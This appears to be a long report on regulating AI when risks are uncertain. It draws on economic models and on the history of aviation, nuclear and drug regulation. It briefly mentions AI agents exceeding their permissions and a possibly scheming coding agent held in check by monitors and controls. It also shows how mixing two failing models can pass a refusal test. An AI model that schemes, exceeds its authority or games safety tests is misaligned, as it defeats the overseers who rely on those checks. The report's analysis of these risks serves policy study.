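A regulator can sometimes get information from a firm without inspecting it, by offering it several options and seeing which it chooses. In 1982 the economists David Baron and Roger Myerson worked out how to do this for a monopolist whose costs the regulator does not know. A low-cost monopolist wants to pretend that its costs are high so that it can charge more. The regulator therefore offers a menu of prices and payments, designed so that each firm earns most from the option meant for its true costs. The regulator must let the low-cost firm earn extra profit for being honest. To limit that profit, the regulator makes the high-cost option less attractive, so a high-cost firm produces less than would be ideal.

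The economist Roland Fryer applies this approach to AI in his March 2026 article *The Economics of Regulating AI*. He says that companies he works with dropped hiring algorithms that had chosen more on merit than people did, because the legal risk was not worth it. He would offer AI companies a choice between opening their systems fully to a certified auditor in return for lighter compliance duties, and keeping their secrets but paying for any harm they cause, whether or not they were careless.

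Suppose a safe developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and a risky developer has a 1 in 20 chance. Their expected damages on the liability track are $10 million and $500 million. The audit track costs $5 million, plus a $1 billion penalty if the auditor finds a concealed danger. If auditors catch 60% of risky developers and never accuse a safe one, the audit track costs a safe developer $5 million and a risky one $605 million on average. The safe developer therefore chooses the audit and the risky one chooses liability, so the regulator can tell them apart by their choices.

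If auditors catch only 40%, the audit track costs the risky developer $405 million, so it chooses the audit too and the regulator learns nothing from the choice. The menu also assumes the developer could pay the full $10 billion.

The approach fails more fundamentally if the developer does not know its own risk. A developer that believes its chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 will choose the audit track even if the real chance is 1 in 20. Its choice reveals only what it believes, so the regulator depends entirely on an auditor noticing a danger that the developer missed. Menus are therefore more useful for things developers know, such as what a safeguard costs them or what their internal tests found.

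### Adopting slowly while learning about harms

The models so far were mostly not written with a fast-improving technology in mind. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but may turn out to be harmful. Each sector can keep the old technology or switch to the new one. A disaster may or may not be coming, and if it comes, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. If damages are large, a sector should switch only when

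$$\alpha Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho - g_O} + \frac{(\delta-\alpha)\,Q_N}{\rho - g_N}\right]$$

The left side is the immediate gain from switching, where $Q_N$ and $Q_O$ are the productivity of the new and old technologies and $\alpha$ is how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss, which is the current belief that a disaster is coming ($\mu$), times the rate at which it would arrive ($\lambda$), times the chance that the sector could not switch back ($\eta$), times the lost output and lasting damage. The damage grows with $\delta$, the harm per unit of the new technology's productivity. $\rho$ is the discount rate, and $g_N$ and $g_O$ are the two technologies' growth rates.

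As time passes without a disaster, $\mu$ falls and more sectors should switch. If society initially puts a 10% probability on a disaster that would take ten years on average to appear, ten years without one lower that probability only to about 4%. Acemoglu and Lensman find that sectors should usually switch slowly at first, then faster once society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

They also find that, after an initial period, a faster-growing technology should spread more slowly. Damages grow with the technology's capabilities, so the last term in the formula becomes enormous as $g_N$ approaches $\rho$. Most of the benefit also lies far in the future, so a short delay gives up little of it.

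Firms that bear only part of the damage from a technology adopt it too fast, and sometimes in the wrong order across sectors. A separate tax for each sector could correct this, but the regulator would need to know the damages in each one. Banning the most dangerous uses until the risk has fallen is cruder but can still raise welfare, and the regulator would only need to identify the worst sectors rather than estimate the damages in all of them.

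Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the harms at the same rate however widely it uses the technology. They call this a simplification and argue that people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread. But in Gans's model, society learns only from use, so delaying adoption also delays the information that was supposed to justify the delay. This is closer to Depp's claim that much safety knowledge comes from deployment.

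A more doubtful assumption for frontier AI is that there is one technology whose danger is fixed. Ten years without incident would be reassuring if the model stayed the same, but ten months without incident from one model are much weaker evidence of its successor's safety, because the successor may be able to do things that the first could not. Carpenter and colleagues also ask how anyone would estimate the damages in the formula before they occur.

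### Rules that hold up whatever the developer learns

Koh and Sanguanmoo give the regulator much less information. In their model, a developer learns privately about a technology's harms and benefits as it builds more of the technology, and development can't be reversed. The regulator does not know what the developer will learn, how fast, or whether it will learn anything. If the two were equally optimistic about the technology, the developer would want to go at least as far as the regulator would. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule with the best worst-case result.

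The answer is a fixed fee for starting, no further tax, and a hard limit on how far development may go. Because the fee doesn't rise as work continues, it doesn't distort the developer's decision about when to stop. If the developer receives bad news and stops early, the regulator would have wanted it to stop too. The limit is for a developer optimistic enough to continue when the regulator, knowing the same facts, would stop.

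A tax that rises steadily with development can do arbitrarily badly. In the worst case, the developer learns nothing for a while and then watches for a disaster that doesn't come. Each stage without a disaster makes it just confident enough to pay the tax and continue, although the regulator would have stopped long before. Koh and Sanguanmoo think this pattern is natural where harms are rare and extreme, such as an engineered pandemic. Their result agrees with Weitzman's preference for quantity limits when overshooting would be very harmful.

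The regulator still has to choose the limit using its own beliefs about the technology. It should move the limit only in response to what it learns itself, and should not raise it because a developer has become more confident. Koh and Sanguanmoo conclude that expertise inside the regulator matters. The regulator can apply their rule without knowing what the developer knows, but the rule works better if the regulator understands the technology.

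The model's weak point when applied to AI is that it represents the progress of development with a single number. Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest using the amount of computation used in training. But developers can get more capability from the same computation by improving their algorithms, so danger could grow while the number stays under the limit. The model also has only one developer, so it leaves out the possibility that a rival under another government continues development.

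### Tests that developers can game

A regulator may also be able to see only a sample of a model's answers. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) examines when a rule can keep every non-compliant provider out of the market and still attract every compliant one, avoiding both false approvals and false restrictions. Providers pay an entry fee and choose a licence, under which the amount they can earn depends on how their model performs on the regulator's test. A well-designed licence is profitable on average only for providers that comply.

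Suppose a rule requires a service to refuse at least 90% of dangerous biology requests and at least 90% of dangerous hacking requests. Model A refuses 100% of the biology requests but only 84% of the hacking requests, and model B does the reverse, so both fail. A service that sends each request to A or B at random refuses 92% of each kind and passes, although the developer has improved neither model.

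No licence can fix this, because the mixed service's expected earnings are the average of what A and B would earn separately. If the mixed service makes a profit, at least one of the failing models would too. The regulator could treat such mixtures as failures, but it would also have to reject a single sound model that refuses 92% of both kinds, because the two would get the same test results.

Singh and colleagues prove that a rule can avoid both errors only if every random mixture of failing models also fails. (The set of failing results must also include its own boundary.) A rule that requires a minimum score on a single average meets the mixture condition, because mixing two models that average below 90% cannot produce an average above 90%. Checklists of several tests usually don't meet it, and neither do rules based on a model's score for the group it serves worst.

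This is a problem for alignment standards because averages can hide the failures that matter most. If the regulator replaced the checklist with one average over all dangerous requests, a developer could make up for weak refusals of biology requests with strong refusals of hacking requests. Giving biology more weight would help, but someone would have to decide how much worse a biological attack is than a cyberattack.

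Singh and colleagues tested their licences on bird photographs, using training data in which 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water. A model that often relied on the background could not earn back its 15-unit entry fee, while a model trained to rely on it less reached the maximum of 250. The regulator in this experiment knew in advance which shortcut to look for, but a regulator of frontier models often would not.

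The proof also assumes that providers know how their own models will perform and decline a licence if they expect to lose money on it. A developer that has never measured how often its agent exceeds its permissions cannot tell whether to expect a loss, and if such failures are rare, measuring their rate would take a very large number of tests.

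## How aircraft and nuclear safety standards were set

Aviation and nuclear regulators have long had to limit failures that are too rare to measure. Both began with little knowledge of the risks and chose numerical targets based partly on guesses. Commercial flying still became very safe. Nuclear power has had few serious accidents, but critics say its regulators made it unaffordable in the United States.

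### Where one in a billion came from

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify each new type of airliner before it carries passengers. It requires that any failure condition that would normally destroy the aircraft be "extremely improbable", which it interprets as about one in a billion flight hours. The limits are looser for less severe failures, at about one in 10 million hours for a failure that could kill a few people and about one in 100,000 hours for one that might cause injuries.

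The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces the strictest figure to British officials who were certifying Concorde, the supersonic airliner, in the 1960s. They reasoned as follows:

1. Severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours.
2. Roughly 10% of them came from the design of the aircraft's systems, so such accidents should happen less than once per 10 million hours.
3. Adding up the probabilities of every possible system failure was impractical. The officials therefore assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share of the allowance.

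$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

The officials based the accident rate on experience, but they only roughly estimated the systems' share and had no count to support the figure of 100. They also avoided deciding how safe flying ought to be, because their calculation only kept new aircraft from being more dangerous than existing ones.

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the same number since, although fleets have grown much larger. If 4,800 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 45 years, they fly 648 million hours in total. Over those hours, a design that only just met the standard would have about 65 disasters from system failures. By that arithmetic, the number is far too lax for a modern fleet.

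Airliners do much better partly because the FAA doesn't let manufacturers rely on the number alone. It prohibits designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, and a manufacturer cannot call a failure extremely improbable if experience indicates that it can happen. The FAA treats the figures as one aid to engineering judgement and states that they are not accident-rate goals. It has kept them because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service.

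The FAA gave up on using probabilities to set standards for emergency exits and lighting. Evacuations vary so much that it could not define scenarios against which a manufacturer could demonstrate compliance, so it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. The FAA resorted to prescriptive rules because it lacked the knowledge for a performance standard, whereas critics of AI regulation usually argue that a regulator with little knowledge should avoid prescriptive rules. Such rules are reasonable for an evacuation slide, which engineers understand well and rarely redesign, but would be much less reasonable for a method of training AI models.

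### Certifying how software is made

Modern airliners depend on software, which fails when it meets a situation that its designers handled wrongly, rather than by wearing out as a pump does. Such situations may be very rare. Testing cannot establish a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that this would take more than 100,000 years, even with ten copies running side by side. Experience in service isn't enough either. The computer scientist John Rushby observes that 100 million hours of flight by the Airbus A320 family without a catastrophic failure show only that the rate is probably no worse than one in 100 million hours. He writes in *Explaining Certification* that an engineer needs some other reason to believe that the software is good.

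Regulators get that other reason from how a company made the software. The main guidelines, DO-178, first appeared in 1982. The 1992 version, DO-178B, assigns each piece of software a level according to the worst harm its failure could cause. The highest level has 66 objectives, and the lowest level with any objectives has 28. Developers must write detailed requirements, trace each one to the code and the tests, and have people outside the development team do some of the checks. DO-178B generally lets developers choose their methods, but its objectives concern the work and its documents rather than a failure rate.

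It is not obvious why more checks of this kind should make software fail less often than once in a billion hours. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, offers an explanation based on the probability that software has any flaw that could ever cause a safety failure:

$$P(\text{failure}) \le P(\text{flawed}) \times P(\text{failure} \mid \text{flawed})$$

Flawless software never fails, so the chance of failure depends on how likely the software is to be flawed and how likely flawed software is to fail. Nuclear regulators assume that the software in a reactor's protection system is flawed and require enough testing to show that it would fail less than once in every 1,000 times it is called on. Aircraft regulators in effect assume that flawed software will fail, so they need the development process to make flaws extremely unlikely.

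Rushby doubts that DO-178B makes flaws as unlikely as one in a billion. Based on incidents in service, he thinks recent software may fail about once in 10 million hours, or more often. If the extensive testing of complete aircraft accounts for a factor of 1,000, the process itself may make flaws only as rare as one in 10,000. He admits that these are rough guesses. He concludes that certification seems to work rather well, but that nobody knows exactly how well, or why.

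Essentially all the flight-software failures that Rushby reviewed came from wrong requirements, and none came from programming errors. DO-178B is good at finding where code differs from its requirements, but it is much weaker at finding requirements that are themselves dangerous.

The guidelines have also erred towards strictness. Rushby thinks they remove programming defects at great cost. Engineers who wanted to check software by mathematical proof also struggled to get credit for it, because many of the objectives explicitly called for a "test". A revision that addressed this began in 2005 and was finished in January 2012. Aviation can tolerate such delays because new generations of aircraft arrive 10 or 20 years apart.

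### Learning from crashes and near misses

Rushby attributes much of aviation's safety record to the investigation of accidents and incidents. Investigators look for underlying causes, and regulators and manufacturers use the findings in later standards. A regulator can therefore start with a poor standard and improve it, as long as failures are visible and people report them honestly.

Near misses are harder to learn from because nobody outside the cockpit may notice them. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Some weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about when to descend. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. In 1976, the FAA and NASA set up a confidential reporting system. NASA runs it because pilots would hesitate to report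 their mistakes to the FAA, which can take away their licences.

Competition between airlines did not spread United's warning, although every airline would have benefited from it, and rival AI developers may be no better at sharing warnings. Rushby warns that criminal prosecutions after accidents threaten aviation's culture of disclosure, and AI developers who fear lawsuits may also be reluctant to report problems.

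Software has also made flying safer. Half of all aviation deaths used to occur when disoriented pilots flew into the ground. Enhanced ground-warning systems, which depend on software, have largely eliminated these crashes. A software standard strict enough to keep these systems off aircraft would have been a false restriction that led to many more deaths.

### What the regulator did not know about the 737 MAX

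On 8 March 2017, the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, the twelfth derivative of a design from 1967. The aircraft had new flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too steeply. MCAS relied on one such sensor at a time. When a sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the software repeatedly forced the nose down until the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in similar circumstances in March 2019, killing 157 people.

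The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. In 2011, Rushby had defended such delegation, with some hesitation, because company engineers know their systems better than outsiders could and because it gives the FAA more people to do the checking. Delegation is a sensible response when a company knows more than its regulator, but the engineers' knowledge helps the regulator only if they pass it on. Governments that delegate checks to private AI auditors would rely on reasoning similar to Rushby's.

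Important facts about the Boeing 737 MAX did not reach the FAA engineers certifying it. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to react to an unexpected activation of MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not report this to the FAA. During development, Boeing also gave MCAS more power to move the tail. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that some FAA flight-test staff knew of this change but key certification engineers did not. Pilots did not know about MCAS either, because Boeing had removed it from their manuals.

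The House committee blames "grossly insufficient oversight" and regulatory capture. Its Democratic staff wrote the report, and capture is hard to prove. But the gap in knowledge would have been dangerous even if the agency's motives had been perfect. The committee also notes that Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had complied with the regulations. If they were right, the false approval resulted from the standard itself as well as from the people applying it.

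After the first 737 Max crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November 2018 on how crews should respond, and it completed a risk analysis on 3 December, as FlightGlobal reported. The FAA predicted 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years in a fleet of 4,800 aircraft if nobody fixed the flaw, according to Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019). At 3,000 flight hours a year per aircraft, that is one fatal accident per 42 million hours, about 24 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure condition.

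The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction. Its administrator later said the agency had believed the directive was enough, Aerospace America reported. The agency had concluded that 99 of 100 crews could follow the directive and react within ten seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). In a calculation of this kind, predicted crashes rise in proportion to the share of crews who fail, so a failure rate of one in ten would have raised the prediction to about 150. The failure rate was one of the most important numbers in the analysis and also the weakest, since the FAA's current guidance says that estimating the probability of crew errors is not feasible.

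An average of 15.4 crashes in 45 years is about one every three years. The FAA did not ground the aircraft until after the second crash, which came 14 weeks after the analysis.

In 2020, Congress told the FAA to make manufacturers document failure modes and pilots' response times more clearly. The agency's 2024 guidance carries out that instruction. It addresses the right weakness, but it came more than five years after the first 737 MAX crash.

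### Nuclear rules before risk estimates

The Atomic Energy Commission, the first US regulator of nuclear power, understood the physics of reactors but had almost no accidents to learn from. In 1957 it published an estimate that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people, but it could not reliably say how likely one was. It therefore wrote design rules around imagined accidents, such as the sudden break of a large cooling pipe. Builders had to show that the reactor would survive such an accident even if one piece of safety equipment also failed. Several layers of protection, including a strong containment building, were meant to protect against accidents the regulator had not imagined.

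A regulator can instead require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case can fit a new design better than a general standard can, but someone has to examine it critically. Rushby cites the independent review of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, that crashed in 2006. The review found the aircraft's safety case worthless.

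The first serious attempt to estimate the probability of reactor accidents came in 1975, after much of the US fleet had been designed. The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), directed by MIT professor Norman Rasmussen, examined two American reactors. His team drew trees of possible events, such as a pipe leaking, then a pump failing to start, then a backup failing. They assigned a probability to each branch and multiplied the probabilities along each path that led to a melted core. They estimated about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.

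Critics objected most strongly to multiplying the failure probabilities. Two pumps that each fail once in 100 attempts will both fail once in 10,000 attempts only if their failures are independent. At the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to the cables, and the fire disabled several safety systems meant to back each other up. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's method but found that it had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group could not say whether the estimate was too high or too low. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had replaced the earlier regulator, withdrew its support for the study's summary and stopped treating the overall risk figure as reliable.

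Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A control room indicator showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. They misread the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment held, and little radiation escaped.

The NRC's design rules focused on large pipe breaks, but the Reactor Safety Study had found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk. The study was therefore more useful for identifying the main sources of risk than for estimating the total risk. The industry had also had a warning in 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators there made a similar mistake but recovered in time. The lesson did not reach the crew at Three Mile Island. After the accident,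 the NRC required better training and control rooms, and the industry founded an institute to share operating experience between plants.

### How safe is safe enough

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did not publish goals for how much risk nuclear power should impose until 1986. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. Americans' risk of accidental death was about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the goal came to about 1 in 2 million a year. The NRC set a similar 0.1% goal for cancer deaths.

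The 5 in 10,000 came from accident data. The 0.1% was a value judgment that research could not have settled, and the NRC published it as one. The agency could then judge a proposed rule against a stated level of acceptable risk, which AI regulators do not yet have. In 1990 it added a more practical benchmark of one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years, which engineers could compare with their estimates for each plant.

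It is hard to tell whether actual accident rates match those estimates. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five have had major core melts: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. The Reactor Safety Study's rate would predict about one. A single tsunami caused all three melts at Fukushima, so the five melts came from three separate accidents. At the study's rate, the chance of at least three accidents is about 8%. Five independent melts would be much stronger evidence against the study, because the chance of at least that many is about 0.4%. The Chernobyl reactor also had a very different design from the two reactors in the study.

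The United States has had one major core melt in roughly 5,000 reactor-years of commercial operation. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900 per reactor-year. Even after almost 70 years, that range is too wide to show whether American plants meet the NRC's benchmark. Regulators have to rely on data about smaller failures, such as pumps that did not start, and on models that connect these failures to disasters.

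### The charge that nuclear rules became too strict

Critics argue that nuclear regulation went from false approvals to false restrictions. During the 1970s and 1980s, changing requirements forced builders to redesign plants already under construction while paying interest on loans for plants that earned nothing. US construction costs rose several times over. Where utilities burned coal instead, air pollution probably killed many more people than additional reactors would have. A regulator that is blamed for meltdowns but not for coal pollution has a reason to be too strict.

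One reply is that regulation explains only part of the cost. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) attributes more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 to factors such as labour supervision. Regulation may still have caused some of that increase, since changing rules and heavy inspection can require more supervision and rework. Another reply is that lax safety was expensive too. The cleanup at Three Mile Island took about 14 years and cost around $1 billion, and the accident damaged public support for the whole industry.

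Both sides may be right about different rules. Before 1979, regulators wrongly approved plants because they had neglected operators and small leaks, and some later requirements probably cost more than they were worth. The NRC partly accepted the criticism about cost, but only after the owners of earlier plants had paid to comply. It now generally has to show that a new requirement for an existing plant brings a substantial safety benefit that justifies its cost.

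### What carries over to AI alignment

An AI regulator could not repeat the Concorde calculation because it has no accepted rate of serious accidents, no estimate of the share caused by misalignment, and no rough count of the ways a model could fail catastrophically. The nearest equivalent to the Concorde baseline may be the record of human workers. A standard could require that an AI agent exceed its authority no more often than employees doing the same job. That might be strict enough for errors such as deleting files, but it would be too lax for an agent that can copy itself or act thousands of times faster than an employee.

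Four differences make the older methods hard to transfer:

- **Known physics.** Engineers can calculate how much heat a reactor produces after it shuts down. They have no comparable theory of what a model will do when someone gives it new tools.
- **Stable designs.** Regulators could compare the 737 MAX with half a century of earlier 737s, and still missed the danger in one new piece of software. A new frontier model may differ from its predecessor in abilities that nobody planned.
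- **Countable failures.** Everyone agrees when an airliner has crashed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for frontier AI, notes that it is unclear which hazardous events developers should be looking for. Its example is a badly specified goal, which might count as a hazard in any system or only in a superintelligent one that schemes against its users.
- **Separate accidents.** Aircraft usually crash one at a time, and regulators can ground the rest. Many copies of an AI model share the same flaws and may meet the same trigger at once, as the Fukushima reactors met the same tsunami.

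These differences also limit proposals to grade AI hazards as governments grade nuclear facilities. The US Department of Energy sorts its own facilities by how much radioactive material they hold. An accident at a facility in the highest category could do significant harm beyond the site, while one in the lowest category could do only local harm. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews similar ideas for AI, in which regulators would set risk categories and acceptable thresholds in advance. Under one proposal, called affirmative safety, a developer would have to show that its activities keep certain risks below those thresholds.

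Grading AI systems by hazard would concentrate scrutiny on the most dangerous ones, but their hazard is harder to measure than a nuclear facility's. Physicists know roughly what a gram of plutonium can do, and the Energy Department can measure how many grams a building holds. Training compute is the closest AI equivalent, and it predicts harm much less reliably. A category based on what a system can reach, such as a power grid or a disposable sandbox, would be easier to verify, though it would have to change whenever a customer connected the system to something new. Requiring developers to prove that their systems are below a threshold moves work from the regulator to the developer, but neither may be able to measure the risk.

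In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues explain that licensing authorities routinely approve new systems of a known kind before anyone has built them. The authorities cannot test the finished system, so they judge whether the argument for it is reasonable given its predecessors, evidence about its components, and mature theory. A new kind of system, such as a superintelligence, has no predecessors and no mature theory behind it. Barrett and colleagues think that reviewers could then judge only the quality of the reasoning, much as scientists review each other's papers.

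The next frontier model probably falls between these cases. It has predecessors, but no mature theory predicts which of their properties it will keep. Barrett and colleagues suggest changing the system until the decision becomes easier. In their example, a fictional robotics company wants to use an AI coding agent that might be scheming. By adding controls around the agent, the company can rely partly on ordinary engineering evidence about those controls instead of establishing whether the agent is scheming.

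Rushby recommends something similar for aircraft. A simple monitor can check whether a complicated system breaks a safety requirement, and if the system does, other systems ignore its outputs. The monitor may be simple enough to certify even if the system it checks is not. For an AI agent, a small program could refuse any command to delete a customer's database, and an inspector could check that program with methods close to those in DO-178. The monitor protects only against dangers that someone thought to write into its requirements, and faulty requirements have also been the usual source of problems in aircraft software.

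## How medicine approval and bank capital rules were set

Medicines regulators can directly measure what aviation and nuclear regulators had to estimate. They can require a company to give a drug to a thousand patients and a placebo to a thousand others, and compare the two groups. Bank supervisors cannot run such an experiment. They need to know how much a bank could lose in a very bad year, and they came to depend on the banks' own models for much of the answer.

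### From proof of safety to proof of efficacy

In the mid-1930s the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to stop the sale of Banbar, a worthless diabetes remedy that some patients took instead of insulin. The law banned false claims about a drug's effects only if the seller meant to defraud, and the seller produced thank-you letters from customers. Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* describes how officials matched some of the letters with death certificates showing that the writers had died of diabetes. The seller still won because the court found no intent to defraud.

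In 1937 a company dissolved a new antibacterial drug in a chemical relative of antifreeze and sold the mixture without testing it. The mixture killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 with a law that required companies to submit safety data before selling a new drug. A company could start selling the drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days, or within 180 if the agency extended the deadline. The company did not have to show that the drug worked.

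Congress added that requirement in 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver had held hearings since 1959 on expensive drugs of doubtful value, but his bill probably would not have passed without the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide, a sedative, had caused birth defects in more than 10,000 babies in 46 countries. The FDA had already kept it off the US market under the 1938 law, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that an efficacy rule would not have prevented the birth defects.

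Under the 1962 law, companies could no longer sell a new drug just because the FDA had not objected. The agency gained control over how companies tested drugs on people, and companies had to supply "substantial evidence" that a drug worked. The Fourth Circuit's *Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc. v. Richardson* (1972), an appeal over a drug approved under the old law, quotes the law's definition of this evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. Congress left the FDA to work out what made an investigation adequate.

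### What a randomised trial gives the regulator

Before a trial, the company knows much more about its drug than the FDA does. A well-run trial lets the FDA judge the drug without learning everything the company knows, or even understanding how the drug works:

1. The company states in advance which result will count as success.
2. A computer assigns each patient at random to the drug or to a placebo, so that apart from chance the groups differ only in what they take.
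3. Neither the patients nor the researchers know who is taking what, so their hopes cannot colour the results.
4. The company accounts for every patient, including those who drop out or die.
5. FDA reviewers check whether the difference between the groups is larger than chance would plausibly produce.

The FDA adopted some of these rules after seeing how companies slanted their results. In an article for the agency, Linda Bren describes a painkiller trial that found no effect overall. When the researchers split the patients into groups, they found an effect only in those with moderate or severe pain. Their next trial found an effect only in those with mild pain.

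A randomised, blinded trial of about 1,600 patients, reported in 1980, seemed to show that the drug Anturane prevented sudden death after a heart attack. But the company had left nine deaths out of the results, eight of them among patients on the drug. The evidence of benefit disappeared once reviewers put the excluded patients back.

The last step needs a cut-off. Reviewers can summarise a simple trial with one number:

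$$Z = \frac{\bar{T} - \bar{P}}{\sigma\sqrt{2/n}}$$

Here $\bar{T}$ and $\bar{P}$ are the average results in the drug and placebo groups, $n$ is the number of patients in each group, and $\sigma$ measures how much results vary between patients. By convention, a trial succeeds if $Z$ is above 1.96, and a useless drug would succeed 2.5% of the time. The FDA long expected two successful trials, and a useless drug would pass both about once in 1,600 attempts.

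This convention is not based on how much each of the two errors harms patients. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, call such values arbitrary and note that medicine took them from other industries, particularly manufacturing. A factory that rejects a good batch loses some money, but patients may die if a regulator rejects a good cancer drug.

### The drugs that never arrived

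Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs containing a new chemical in the United States each year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, blamed the 1962 law for the entire fall. He estimated how the number of new drugs had varied with market size before 1962, and used this to project that companies would have kept introducing about 41 a year without the law.

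Peltzman found that patients lost far more from missing out on effective drugs than they saved by no longer wasting money on useless ones. The net cost was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on all drug purchases. This figure leaves out any injuries that the law prevented, because he treated safety separately.

At about the same time, thalidomide made doctors and companies more cautious, safety tests became more sophisticated, and researchers may have used up the easier discoveries. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, object that Peltzman's method attributed the effects of all these changes to regulation. They used Britain as a comparison because it had a similar industry but did not require formal proof of efficacy until 1971.

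Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. From this difference, Grabowski and colleagues estimated that the American law multiplied the cost of a new drug by 1.8 to 2.3, which accounts for more than a third of the total rise in cost. They chose assumptions that would understate the law's effect. For example, they treated the whole British decline as unrelated to regulation, although Britain had started reviewing the safety of new drugs in 1963.

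Keeping a drug off the market is a false restriction only if the drug would have worked. Peltzman's data from three groups of medical experts suggested that fewer than 10% of new drugs had been ineffective, both before and after the 1962 law. But when the FDA reviewed more than 3,000 drugs that it had approved for safety alone, over 1,100 products left the market. The two counts differ partly because Peltzman studied new chemicals, while the FDA's review included many combinations of old ones. The FDA also wanted evidence from controlled studies, which some drugs that experts believed in may never have had. The law probably kept useful drugs from patients, but nobody has a reliable count.

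### Vioxx

In 1999 the FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller that was easier on the stomach than older ones. The next year, in a trial of about 8,000 patients, more people had heart attacks on Vioxx than on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck, which made Vioxx, suggested that naproxen protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Merck was right.

Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial that compared it with a placebo. Patients on Vioxx had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patients a year, compared with 0.78 for patients on the placebo. David Graham, a safety scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The estimate is rough because they multiplied the added risk seen in studies by the number of people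 who took the drug.

A harm of this size is easy to miss before approval. In a six-month trial with 1,000 patients in each group, those rates would produce about four events on placebo and seven or eight on Vioxx, a difference that chance could easily explain. Millions of people then took the drug, so even a small added risk led to a large number of heart attacks.

The 2.5% convention could not have prevented this, because it limits only the chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. Vioxx did relieve pain, but its approval trials were not designed to measure the harm it caused. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to order safety studies after approval.

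### A different error rate for each disease

Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated which error rate in drug approval would do the least harm for each of 25 deadly diseases. They minimised essentially the same expected loss as in the formula at the start of this report, but also counted the harm to trial patients who take a useless drug and the harm of delaying a good drug while the trial runs.

Their calculation needs a number for each type of harm. They score harm from 0 (none) to 1 (death). A false approval costs a patient 0.07, the average severity of adverse effects from medical treatment in the United States. A false restriction costs as much as the disease itself, which they calculate from its deaths and disability. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. They also assume that half of all drugs entering these trials work. The best cut-off for $Z$ is then

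$$z^* = \frac{d}{2} - \frac{1}{d}\ln\frac{B}{A}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the costs of a false approval and a false restriction, and $d$ is the value of $Z$ to expect if the drug works. For pancreatic cancer, the best trial has 1,027 patients in each group, which makes $d$ about 2.8. A false restriction does about ten times as much harm as a false approval, so the cut-off falls to about 0.6. A useless drug would pass 27.9% of the time.

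| Disease | Severity | Error rate that minimises harm | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
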